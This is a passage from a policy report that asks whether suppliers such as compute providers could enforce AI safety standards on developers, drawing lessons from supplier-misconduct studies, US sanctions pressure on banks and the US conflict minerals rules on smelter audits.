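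Moving orders to Portugal does not make a factory in Dhaka safer. A compute provider could protect itself in the same way, by quietly dropping a developer that then rents the same capacity elsewhere. The French results also suggest that outsiders must be able to name the companies involved, and few people could name the reseller that supplied a small developer's chips.

### Whether pressure from customers improves conduct

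There is some evidence that losing orders makes suppliers behave better. Bisetti and colleagues found that suppliers' environmental and social records improved after importers cut their purchases, and improved more after bigger cuts. Suppliers that had not lost orders did not improve. Trade recovered only where a supplier had both lost orders and improved, which is roughly how a good enforcement scheme should work. However, importers may have cut back most after the worst incidents, which suppliers had the most reason to fix anyway.

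In *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2025) asked whether the possibility of losing a customer prevents misconduct. They combined records of penalties from American regulators with data on about 11,000 listed companies between 2000 and 2022. Workplace safety violations were the most common offense. In a typical year, 11.2 percent of the companies had a violation on record. Companies with a major customer, meaning one that supplied at least 10 percent of their revenue, were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a violation than otherwise similar companies.

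Their penalties were also 23.4 percent lower, but this figure deserves less weight. Most companies paid nothing in most years, and the paper's method of handling those zeros makes the percentage sensitive to the units used to measure penalties.

Smaller companies are more likely to have a major customer and less likely to attract a regulator's attention, so some of the difference could reflect who gets caught. Chen and colleagues adjusted for size in several ways and still found an effect. They also looked at companies that reported a major customer for the first time. These companies were already 3.8 points less likely to have a violation than similar companies that had yet to report one, and the gap widened by 1.9 points afterwards. The initial gap suggests that companies clean up to win a big customer, or that big customers choose clean suppliers. The later widening is better evidence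 that having a major customer reduces violations.

The effect was stronger when the customer could easily find a similar product elsewhere. Suppliers tended to lose major customers after violations with high penalties, and their sales and profits suffered more than those of other violators. Violations with low penalties had no clear effect of this kind. An AI developer might therefore expect its partners to overlook a late safety report, even if they would react to a disaster.

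Close ties can also spread bad behavior. Yang and Zou (2025), in *Contagion of corporate misconduct in the supply chain*, studied 723 listed Chinese companies and found that misconduct by a supplier or customer was followed by more misconduct at the company. They argue that companies learn bad habits from their customers and that suppliers' misconduct spills over in a similar way. The pattern could also arise because regulators who catch one company look harder at its partners. If Yang and Zou are right, a compute provider that works closely with a reckless developer might become more careless instead of restraining the developer.

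### Whether suppliers can influence their customers

Good behavior seems to spread only from customers to suppliers. Dai, Liang and Ng (2019), in *Socially Responsible Corporate Customers*, compared the social and environmental ratings of companies in 34,117 customer-supplier pairs across 50 countries between 2003 and 2015. When a customer had a high rating, its suppliers' ratings tended to improve later, but a supplier's rating had no detectable effect on its customers' ratings.

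Responsible customers might choose suppliers that were going to improve anyway. To account for this, Dai and colleagues compared customers whose shareholders had narrowly passed a proposal about social responsibility with customers whose shareholders had narrowly rejected one. In votes this close, the result was largely a matter of luck. A year later, suppliers of the customers that had passed a proposal had better ratings than suppliers of the others, by about a quarter of the usual spread between companies. The ratings are only a rough measure of conduct, but this is fairly good evidence that customers can influence suppliers.

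For AI safety, influence would mostly have to run from suppliers, such as chip makers and compute providers, to their customers. Dai and colleagues found no sign that suppliers generally have such influence.

Their result does not rule out suppliers influencing their customers in AI, though. The usual explanation for customers' influence is bargaining power, since a supplier that refuses a customer's demands can lose the account. Most suppliers are easier to replace than AWS or Nvidia, and Dai and colleagues found that customers had less influence over highly innovative suppliers. A leading developer that cannot find enough computing power elsewhere might therefore have to accept its provider's safety requirements. This is a reasonable guess from the theory, but these studies do not test it. A provider with bargaining power may also have little reason to use it, because the share-price studies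 suggest that suppliers usually lose little when a customer gets into trouble.

Amazon and Google may have more influence over Anthropic as resellers of its models than as suppliers of its computing power. Cloud marketplaces bring in nearly half of its revenue, far above the 10 percent that Chen and colleagues used to define a major customer. The marketplaces also sell competing models, so they could switch fairly easily. Chen and colleagues found the strongest effect when customers could switch easily. On this evidence, a cloud company may have a better chance of enforcing safety standards by refusing to sell a developer's models than by refusing to rent it computers.

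## Sanctions: banks that cut off risky clients

If suppliers usually lose too little from a customer's misconduct to act on it, governments can increase those losses, as they have done for banks. Under American sanctions law, a bank that moves money for a sanctioned client can lose far more than it earned from that client, and banks around the world have dropped clients as a result. The law concerns wars, terrorism and nuclear weapons, not AI safety, but it is probably the most powerful existing example of governments making private firms police one another.

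### How banks check their clients' clients

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes a list of people and companies that Americans may not deal with. The ban also covers any company at least half owned by those on the list. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a bank that broke the rules without knowing it. For a large payment, the maximum civil fine is twice the amount of the payment.

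The rules reach foreign banks through correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for a bank abroad and makes payments for it. If a Turkish manufacturer sells machine parts to a buyer in Dubai for dollars, the two companies' banks probably have no accounts with each other, so each relies on a correspondent in New York, and the payment passes through the United States. A bank without such a correspondent can hardly offer its customers dollars. That would be a serious loss, because the dollar accounted for 50.9 percent of the value of transfers over SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments, in December 2022 (Bank for International Settlements, *CPMI correspondent banking chartpack*, 2023).

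The New York bank has never dealt with the manufacturer or the buyer, but it may be liable if either is on the list. It therefore expects the Turkish bank to carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the money. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) explains that international standards also require correspondent banks to identify everyone involved in a cross-border payment. If the paperwork for the machine parts looks odd, the New York bank can hold the payment and ask where the parts are going. If the answers are poor, it can close the Turkish bank's account. This gives the Turkish bank a reason to check its clients' customers, even though it has no contract with them.

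These rules had existed for decades, but governments seldom enforced them strictly. The case that most alarmed bankers involved BNP Paribas, a French bank that pleaded guilty in 2014 to concealing billions of dollars in transactions with Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid $8.9 billion, according to Borchert and colleagues, after setting aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs. The previous record was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012 over money laundering. The U.S. Justice Department described BNP's penalty as the largest ever imposed in a criminal case. Regulators also barred the bank from certain dollar transactions for a year, which Firstpost's *BNP Paribas agrees to pay $9 bn after pleading guilty* (2014) calls unprecedented.

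IBTimes UK's *BNP Paribas Pays $9bn and Pleads Guilty to Violating US Sanctions* reports that nearly all of the penalty was a forfeiture equal to the full amount of the unlawful transactions. A bank keeps only a small part of the money it moves. With a hypothetical fee of 1 percent, this kind of penalty makes the business unprofitable once the chance of detection passes 1 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the chip distributor in the earlier example. However, BNP had hidden the transactions and had not fully cooperated with investigators, so a bank that simply missed a name on the sanctions list could expect a much smaller penalty.

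### The threat to foreign banks in December 2023

BNP broke American law because its payments went through the United States. A Turkish bank that handles a payment in lira between a Turkish exporter and a Russian factory generally breaks no American law, even if the factory is on the list. Trade can therefore move to routes that avoid Americans, which the blog Moneyness (2024) describes as the main weakness of ordinary sanctions. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) reports that by early 2024, Russia's imports of battlefield goods had nearly returned to their level before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The goods came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

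Secondary sanctions, which penalize outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned party, are meant to close those routes. On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury punish foreign banks for serving Russia's war economy. The White House's *Biden Administration Expands U.S. Sanctions Authorities to Target Financial Facilitators* (2023) lists significant transactions for companies the US had sanctioned for supporting Russia's military industry. It also lists any significant transaction or service involving that industry, including the supply of certain critical goods. The Treasury could freeze an offending bank's American assets or restrict its correspondent accounts.

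Most secondary sanctions apply only to outsiders who knew what they were doing. The new order did not require this knowledge, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia's Military-Industrial Base*. A bank could also be sanctioned over a customer's dealings, even if it had no Russian clients, according to Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024). The Treasury advised banks to send questionnaires to customers that exported the critical goods, and to restrict those that did not answer.

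Senior Treasury official Wally Adeyemo said in February 2024 that bank executives soon began asking for meetings to find out how to keep their access to the dollar. He said their Russian business "pales in comparison" with their business in dollars or with the United States. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported that Washington had not yet punished any foreign bank under the order.

The order had a quick effect in Turkey, where banks halted Russian transactions for a month, according to Moneyness. Turkey's exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were a third lower than a year earlier, at $2.1 billion, according to a Financial Times calculation reported by Turkish Minute. Exports of the goods most useful on the battlefield, such as microchips, to Russia and its neighbors fell 40 percent in a single quarter, to $93 million, according to a Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets.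 The order also disrupted some Turkish payments for Russian oil, although it had not explicitly targeted energy, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

Many large Chinese banks, including the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, also stopped accepting payments from Russian companies, even in yuan, according to press reports cited by BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński found in *Russia's weak spot* that China's exports to Russia fell by double-digit percentages in March and April 2024 compared with a year earlier. But by August they were 10 percent higher than a year earlier, and the total for the first eight months was almost unchanged. That same month, banks in the United Arab Emirates began screening their clients' clients, rejecting payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian.

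Russia's total imports fell from $152 billion in the first half of 2023 to $138 billion in the first half of 2024, then recovered to the previous year's level in the third quarter. The order was not the only cause. Re: Russia's *Cars, Intermediaries, and Defectors* (2024) attributes the swings mainly to the ruble's exchange rate, and part of the recovery to dealers who stocked up on cars before a tax increase. But imports declined in early 2024 even though strong Russian demand and the ruble's increased purchasing power abroad should have raised them. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) attributes this decline to payment difficulties. The timing of the Turkish decline also suggests that the order had an effect, though it faded from the trade figures within about nine months.

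The pressure seems to have worked much better on military goods than on trade as a whole. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* that the European Union's export bans initially raised the cost of this trade by only 19 percent because the goods were rerouted through other countries. More than a third of the rerouted goods passed through Turkey (De La Feld, 2026, *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*). After stricter enforcement and political pressure on the intermediary countries in early 2024, exports fell to 8 percent of their prewar level. The threat to banks was only one part of that pressure, so it does not explain the whole fall.

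### Small banks and middlemen

The banks that gave up Russian clients were mostly large ones with a lot of dollar business. Small Chinese banks near the Russian border took over some of the payments. They had few links to the global financial system, so they had little to lose if the US cut them off. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński point out that these small banks lacked the staff and resources to fully replace the big ones.

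By autumn 2024, middlemen known as payment agents had taken over 70 to 80 percent of payments between Russian and Chinese banks, according to industry sources quoted by Re: Russia. A Russian importer gave the agent rubles, plus a commission of 4 to 5 percent. The agent paid the Chinese supplier from an account in another country, probably with money that Russian exporters had earned and kept abroad, so the importer's rubles never crossed a border. Some Chinese suppliers also set up separate companies for their Russian business, so that any sanctions would fall on those companies and not on the parent.

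Other goods may have reached Russia indirectly. B4Ukraine, a campaign coalition, noticed that Chinese exports to Kazakhstan had grown unusually fast while direct exports to Russia leveled off, and suggested that fear of secondary sanctions might be one reason.

Evasion was expensive, though. The prices Russian buyers paid for export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to a Bank of Finland study described in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Much of that increase probably came before the December order. The payment problems hurt small and medium-sized Russian companies most, since large ones had the lawyers and accountants to find new ways to pay.

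Washington also had reasons to hesitate before carrying out its threat against the biggest offenders. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia* explains that cutting off a major Chinese bank would leave many American companies unable to pay Chinese factories, and supply chains for electronics and medicines might break down. A threat to cut off a very large cloud company would face the same problem, because hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the misconduct would lose their computing services.

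### Lawful clients who lost their banks

Banks also cut off many clients who had done nothing wrong. De-risking means ending business with a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. The Bank for International Settlements has tracked active correspondents, the banks that send or receive payment messages, by counting them for each pair of countries. The table shows how the count changed from 2011 to 2022.

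| Region | All currencies | Dollar payments |
|---|---|---|
| North America | −19% | −19% |
| Asia | −30% | −39% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% |
| Rest of Europe | −34% | −41% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% |

BIS's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* (2021) reports that the number of correspondent relationships fell by another 4 percent in 2020, even though cross-border payments grew in both number and value.

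American fines probably explain part of this decline. In Africa, the number of correspondents shrank by 0.5 percent in 2012, but by 5.8 percent in 2016, after the BNP case. However, the decline began before 2014, and links for euro payments fell by 59 percent in the Caribbean and 55 percent in East Africa, more than dollar links in either place. Banks that close an account may well stop serving the client in every currency, but they may also have been leaving markets that never made them much money.

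Borchert and colleagues asked 91 banks in 28 countries, mainly in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and North Africa, why foreign correspondent banks had stopped serving them. The most common answer, given by 37 percent, was that the business was too small to justify the cost of extra checks. Another 32 percent named stricter enforcement of the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3 percent named weaker demand from their own customers. The answers came from the banks that had lost services, which may not have known their correspondents' real reasons.

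If the first answer is right, making firms check one another has a serious problem. Suppose that proper checks on a client cost $5,000 a year and the client brings in $3,000. The bank will drop the client, however honest the client is. It will keep a riskier client that brings in $1 million, because that revenue easily covers the checks. A compute provider required to run expensive checks on its customers might drop small laboratories and start-ups for the same reason.

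The damage spread to the clients' own businesses. Borchert and colleagues studied 23,751 exporters in Bosnia, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey, comparing those in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent with those in towns where none had. Exporters in the affected towns became less likely to export, sold less abroad when they did, and eventually cut jobs. Higher sales at home made up for only part of the loss. The forthcoming version of *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that small and medium-sized companies were hit especially hard and that some firms closed.

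Migrants and aid agencies had similar trouble. In 2013, the British bank Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, that it would close its account. Somalia had almost no working banks, and many families there lived on money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported problems with banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts.

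Governments often exempt food, medicine and aid from sanctions, but exemptions help little if banks over-comply by refusing lawful business for fear of penalty or blame. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) cites research showing that companies regularly keep restrictions in place after governments lift the sanctions. A bank that refuses a lawful payment usually loses only a small fee, much less than the fine it risks by accepting a prohibited one.

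### Europe's law against obeying Washington

The European Union has tried to counter this pressure with its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the US left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and brought back its secondary sanctions, the EU extended the statute to cover them. Companies could sue for losses from the sanctions, and could ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions if obeying the statute would seriously harm them.

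Most large companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a huge gas project there. In May 2018 it had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that Americans owned more than 30 percent of its shares. Even SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative under EU law, cut off Iranian banks. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) lists Iran's return to the network in 2016 and the new restrictions in 2018. France, Germany and Britain created a company, INSTEX, to settle trade with Iran without dollars. INSTEX completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

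The penalties for breaking the statute were too small to compete. In Germany, the maximum fine was €500,000. A company could also leave Iran and say the business was no longer profitable, which was hard to disprove.

The EU's highest court made that excuse riskier in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had canceled the phone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank on the American list. The court ruled that a company may cancel without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying the sanctions, it must show that it was not. Judges must also consider whether keeping the client would cost the company too much. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, so it could have lost a lot by angering the US government.

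### Fear of blame and fear of fines

Both fears usually push a bank in the same direction, but the war in Ukraine partly separated them. In March 2022, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup announced that they would leave Russia or wind down business there, although Western governments had generally not required banks to leave. Jiao and Wei suggest in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* that pressure from customers and shareholders, executives' own moral views and ordinary business risk all contributed.

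Jiao and Wei found, using records of individual Russian trades, that the Western banks' departure reduced Russian imports from the West by 48.8 percent. The first removal of Russian banks from SWIFT, a legal measure, reduced imports from the EU and the US by 24.2 percent. So a largely voluntary withdrawal did at least as much damage as an official ban. These figures measure how much importers depended on the departing banks, but they are weak evidence of how much blame influenced the banks' decision. Some Western banks, including Austria's Raiffeisen, stayed. Trade with countries such as China suffered less, partly because traders there could switch to the yuan.

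Blame had much less effect on Turkish banks. Western officials had criticized Turkey's trade with Russia since 2022 and traveled to Turkey to warn companies about it. Turkish trade in the most sensitive goods still reached $586 million in 2023, about five times its prewar level. The banks changed their behavior only when the US threatened their access to the dollar. Most of their customers and shareholders had probably never objected to the Russian business, so the banks had little reason to fear blame.

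This comparison suggests that reputational contagion works on companies whose customers and investors care about the misconduct, while legal exposure also works when they do not. The two overlapped even for Western banks, because American supervisors assessed banks on their reputation risk until 2025.

### Which of these conditions AI suppliers share

Banks complied mainly because they could not do without the dollar. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, especially when they are rented, because the provider can cut off access. A chip that has been sold keeps working, whereas every dollar payment needs a bank's cooperation. Small compute providers could serve customers with modest needs that larger providers had dropped, as China's border banks did for risky clients, but they could not meet the needs of leading developers.

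Banks also had a public list, so they did not have to decide for themselves who was guilty. The US government gives chip sellers a similar list, which names foreign companies that may not receive certain exports without a license, but no government publishes one of developers that have broken AI safety standards. Under the December 2023 order, however, banks had to judge for themselves which payments might help Russia's military industry, and many refused payments for clothing and other goods that were not under sanctions. A cloud company told to avoid "unsafe" developers, with no list and no clear definition, might also refuse lawful customers.

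Banks and compute providers differ most in the penalties they face. A bank could lose the full value of a transaction, or its dollar accounts, over a client that brought in a tiny share of its revenue. A compute provider generally faces no penalty for a developer's breach, and the developer may be one of its most valuable customers, as Anthropic is for Amazon. A government would have to threaten the provider with a very large loss to make dropping such a customer worthwhile, and the threat would be hard to carry out because hospitals and businesses depend on the provider's cloud.

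## Conflict minerals: audits at the smelter

American sanctions threaten banks with huge fines and loss of access to the dollar. The United States took a much milder approach to minerals that help pay for wars. A law made companies ask where their metals came from and publish the answer, but it did not ban any purchases. Supporters hoped that consumers and investors would act on the information, so the law is a better test than sanctions of whether reputational contagion can enforce a standard on its own, although the standard concerned war and human rights rather than AI safety.

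The law is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that Congress passed in 2010. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo were earning money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, often by taxing miners, and Congress wanted to reduce that income. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied the results for more than a decade, and *Conflict Minerals* (2024), its final report on the law, explains what companies must do. A company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, must first determine whether its products need any of the four metals. If they do, it must make reasonable inquiries into whether the metals came from Congo or a neighboring country. If they may have, it must carry out due diligence on their source and on whether armed groups benefited, and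 publish a report.

Companies filed their first reports in 2014. The law required only disclosure, so a company that reported that money from the tantalum it bought had funded a militia's weapons would have fully complied.

### Why the industry audits smelters

Tantalum shows how hard these questions are to answer. A miner in eastern Congo digs up coltan, a tantalum ore, often by hand. A local trader sells the ore to an exporter, who ships it to a trading company in Dubai or Hong Kong, which sells it to a smelter in China. The smelter extracts the metal, and another company uses it to make capacitors, small components that store electric charge. These end up on circuit boards in phones, cars and servers. The company that sells the finished product may have around 1,000 suppliers and no direct contact with the smelter, let alone the mine.

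A few hundred smelters and refiners connect thousands of mines to thousands of manufacturers, and for some metals the number is much smaller. *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, found that eight smelters processed most of the coltan exported from Rwanda between 2023 and September 2025. Smelters also mix ore from many places, so afterwards nobody can tell which mine a piece of metal came from. For both reasons, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks smelters in its guidance to investigate their suppliers and submit to regular audits.

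The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, runs the leading audit program. A smelter spends two or three weeks signing agreements, studying the standard and filling in a checklist. It also sends the auditor a list of its mineral transactions at least 14 days before the visit. The auditor picks a sample of transactions for which the smelter must produce paperwork, and spends one to five days at the plant. If any ore comes from a high-risk area, the smelter must also assess whether the mines named in the documents could plausibly have produced that much ore.

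A smelter with faults gets no certificate until the auditor confirms that it has corrected them. According to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Extended Corrective Action Plan*, a smelter that still fails can join a longer program, which requires its senior managers to promise improvements in writing and publish their plan on the company's website. The initiative removes from its own website any smelter that refuses or leaves the audit program.

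Only customers can punish a smelter further. GAO estimates that 79 percent of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from audit programs like this one, and one company said it had removed every smelter that did not conform. But some smelters have withdrawn from the audits, arguing that the American rule does not apply to many of their direct customers. A smelter with enough such customers can lose its certificate without losing much business.

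### What companies were able to find out

In a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023, GAO found that nearly all the companies had made inquiries and most had then done due diligence. Of those, 62 percent still could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbors. Only 15 percent said they could tell whether armed groups had benefited, and all of them reported that no armed group had.

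The figures had improved little over time. GAO (2016) estimated that 67 percent of companies doing due diligence in 2015 could not confirm the source of their minerals, and a later edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* put the share that could not determine the origin at 53 percent for 2022. Each estimate could be off by as much as ten percentage points, so there may have been no real change. The share able to say whether armed groups benefited did rise, from about 3 percent in 2015. Even so, a shopper or investor who wanted to avoid companies that financed militias would have learned very little from these reports.

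Auditors often withhold information that buyers need. Smelters treat the countries they buy from as a trade secret, so some programs tell buyers only whether a smelter's sources are high-risk or low-risk. In April 2026, a group of civil society organizations asked the Responsible Minerals Initiative for stronger transparency requirements (Human Rights Watch, *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re. Advancing Transparency*, 2026).

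A US federal appeals court also weakened the rule, which originally required companies to identify products that they had not found to be "DRC conflict free." The court held that forcing companies to make this statement violated their First Amendment right to free speech. SEC staff then announced that companies did not have to use any such label, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Companies therefore had a good reason to avoid the claim, and none of the 100 in GAO's sample made it. Only seven of all the companies that filed in 2023 submitted an independent audit. A law that made AI companies publicly label their own products or suppliers unsafe might face a similar challenge.

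In 2017, SEC staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left due diligence out of their filings. The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, although mergers and other ordinary business changes explain part of the decline. Some companies seem to have concluded that the SEC would not punish them. One industry source told GAO that others kept reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business. The rule remains in force. According to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), companies still had to file and inquire about the country of origin, but the relief from enforcement still covered some of the due diligence requirements.

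### What happened in Congo

Many buyers avoided the region because that was easier than investigating it, much as banks dropped whole classes of clients. Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, had already banned small-scale mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 until March 2011. When the ban ended, large electronics companies wanted proof of origin that most of the mines could not yet provide.

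In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, Parker and Vadheim (2017) used data on the locations of attacks and mines to study how violence changed in the first years after the law. Looting of civilians increased in the areas the policy affected, and battles between militias shifted toward gold mines. Their explanation is that a militia taxing a mine has some interest in letting the miners and their neighbors earn a living. Once buyers leave and the taxes stop, the militia may do better by robbing people.

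Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, made similar comparisons over a longer period. They estimated that in a territory with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent, relative to their averages before it passed.

*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compares changes in infant deaths in villages near the mines that the policy targeted with changes elsewhere. It estimates that the policy raised the probability of an infant's death by at least 143 percent, and suggests that families who lost their income from mining could afford less health care. The effect of the American law is hard to separate from that of Kabila's ban, which began two months later. The estimate also comes from the early years, before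 most mines could prove where their ore came from, so it may be a poor guide to a mature system.

GAO analyzed violence in eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared territories where the rule was likely to have a strong effect with those where the effect was likely to be weaker, adjusting for factors including mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence. It found no sign that the rule had reduced violence, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines. Gold is easier to smuggle than the other three metals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule does not cover.

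The SEC objected to some of these findings and methods, and GAO made some adjustments that did not materially change the results. Experts told GAO they would never have expected a disclosure rule to reduce the violence much by itself, because the armed groups have many grievances and other sources of money. The M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports, for example, taxes households, crops and people crossing the border.

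Conditions at the mines provide a better argument for the law. A 2017 State Department cable reported that reforms prompted by the rule had reduced the presence of armed groups at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. In research from 2020, households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers. A 2023 report by the International Peace Information Service found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35 percent of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, compared with 55 percent of small gold mines. Gold might have attracted more of them anyway, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the rule. The rule seems to have affected where armed groups made their money more than how much they fought.

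### How smuggled coltan gets a clean record

A smelter's auditor rarely sees a mine, so the audit depends on other people's records. Many of these come from ITSCI, a program the tin and tantalum industry set up in 2010. Officials attach numbered tags to bags of ore from approved mines, and the numbers are supposed to follow the ore to the smelter.

Global Witness investigated the program in Congo and Rwanda, where it researched more than ten mining areas and interviewed over 90 people, and published its findings in 2022. It concluded that about 90 percent of the tagged minerals in one major mining area in South Kivu, and 80 percent in another, came from illicit sources in early 2021 (Global Witness, *ITSCI is Unwilling to Address Failures of its Due Diligence Scheme*, 2022). ITSCI complained of a "lack of balance and evidence" in the report (Mining Weekly, *ITSCI says Global Witness report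 lacks balance, evidence*).

The system faced a harder test in April 2024, when the M23 captured the mines around Rubaya, which produce about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. UN experts estimated that the group was soon making $800,000 a month by taxing coltan. According to Global Witness, traders pay the M23 $4 per kilogram and the Rwandan government $3, and take the ore into Rwanda, where exporters often mix it with local coltan.

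ITSCI had stopped tagging ore at Rubaya in December 2023, so the smuggled ore needed Rwandan tags. Four traders told Global Witness that the ore received tags after they sold it to exporters in the program. One smuggler said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. ITSCI (2026) denies that state officials receive unlimited tags. It says it hands out tags every two weeks based on what each mine can plausibly produce, and that Global Witness wrongly attributes all the growth in Rwanda's exports to smuggling.

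All eight smelters that bought Rwandan coltan passed their audits in 2024 and 2025, and seven of those audits covered at least part of the period when the M23 held the mines. Global Witness believes that at least four of the smelters had probably processed coltan from Rubaya.

Even a careful auditor could miss ore sold under a false origin. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce ten tonnes of coltan a year, and a dishonest exporter sells eight tonnes under the mine's name to each of three smelters. Each smelter's auditor sees a plausible eight tonnes, but the mine has apparently sold 24. Smelters and auditors usually do not know who else buys from the same mine, or how much. German scientists developed a chemical test that can check where ore came from, but Rwanda has refused to use it and questions its reliability.

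The audit body rejects Global Witness's conclusions. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) argues that isolated shipping records cannot show where or when ore was mined, since it may sit in a warehouse for a long time. The initiative says its own auditors review hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the smelter. Its objection to the shipping records is reasonable, and Global Witness relied partly on smugglers' accounts. But the weakness in the auditors' calculation does not depend on any particular shipment, and the initiative is considering adding broader trade data to its checks.

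Exporters suspended from one program can also look for another that will accept them. ITSCI has suspended several, and three of those then turned to a competitor, Better Mining. Traders told Global Witness that two of the three bought coltan from Rubaya while working with Better Mining, which denies having tagged any ore linked to the conflict. ITSCI loses members when it enforces its rules, and a rival that accepts those members gains business. Competing auditors of AI developers would face the same temptation to be lenient.

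### Apple and other well-known buyers

In April 2024, lawyers for the Congolese government sent Apple a formal notice with questions about its minerals. That December they filed criminal complaints in France and Belgium. They accused Apple and its local subsidiaries of covering up war crimes, laundering tainted minerals, handling stolen goods and deceiving consumers, according to Peters & Peters' *Democratic Republic of Congo pursues criminal complaints against European Apple subsidiaries*. Apple disputed the accusations and said it had told its suppliers not to use these minerals from Congo or Rwanda.

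The Paris prosecutor's office closed the case in February 2025, finding the allegations "not sufficiently well-founded," according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Heise online's *Is Apple buying conflict minerals?* reported that an investigation in Belgium was under way at the time.

Apple's instruction also means a buyer is leaving the region, and it may be hard to carry out because smelters usually mix ore from different countries. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC* (2026) reports that Apple did not answer when Global Witness asked how it could avoid Congolese and Rwandan coltan. ITSCI argues that such departures hurt mining communities without addressing the causes of the war. Global Witness nevertheless recommends that companies stop buying Rwandan coltan until the M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they have checked its origin themselves before export.

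Apple also stopped naming its smelters in its 2024 report to the SEC. Global Witness had used such lists to link brands to suspect smelters. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all reported having suspect smelters in their supply chains, so the capacitors in AI servers may contain some of this tantalum. Companies that use tantalum may therefore be better off disclosing less, like the car-parts suppliers that depended heavily on one carmaker.

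Some companies use the audits as a defense. Samsung told Global Witness that it had reviewed its dealings with one of the Chinese smelters and had no concerns, citing the smelter's audit. But ITSCI points out that the audit standard includes a warning that passing does not mean a smelter's material is conflict-free.

### China stops the audits

The audits also depended on the Chinese government's cooperation, because six of the eight smelters are in China. On August 5, 2026, China's commerce ministry barred people and organizations in the country from dealing with the Responsible Business Alliance, the audit body's parent. It accused the alliance of supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang, the region at the center of US allegations of forced labor. Violators could face import and export restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on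 China’s Countermeasure List* (2026). MLex's *Chinese mineral companies urged to halt Responsible Business Alliance cooperation* (2026) reported that, the day after the ban, a Chinese trade association told mineral companies to stop the audits and stop paying fees.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative postponed its audits in China and extended the validity of each Chinese smelter's last audit until further notice, according to its *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026). A smelter that passed in 2025 therefore stays on the approved list without another audit.

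This is awkward for the European Union, whose regulation requires due diligence from importers of the four metals and their ores, but does not cover finished goods such as phones. In October 2025, the European Commission recognized the initiative's audits as a way for importers to show they were meeting their obligations, though importers remain responsible. Steptoe's *Auditing the Auditors* warns that if Chinese smelters cannot take part, the scheme will gradually stop covering the places where much of the processing and risk are. China has a procedure for granting exemptions, but nobody knows how it would work in a case like this.

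### Smelters compared with chip makers and compute providers

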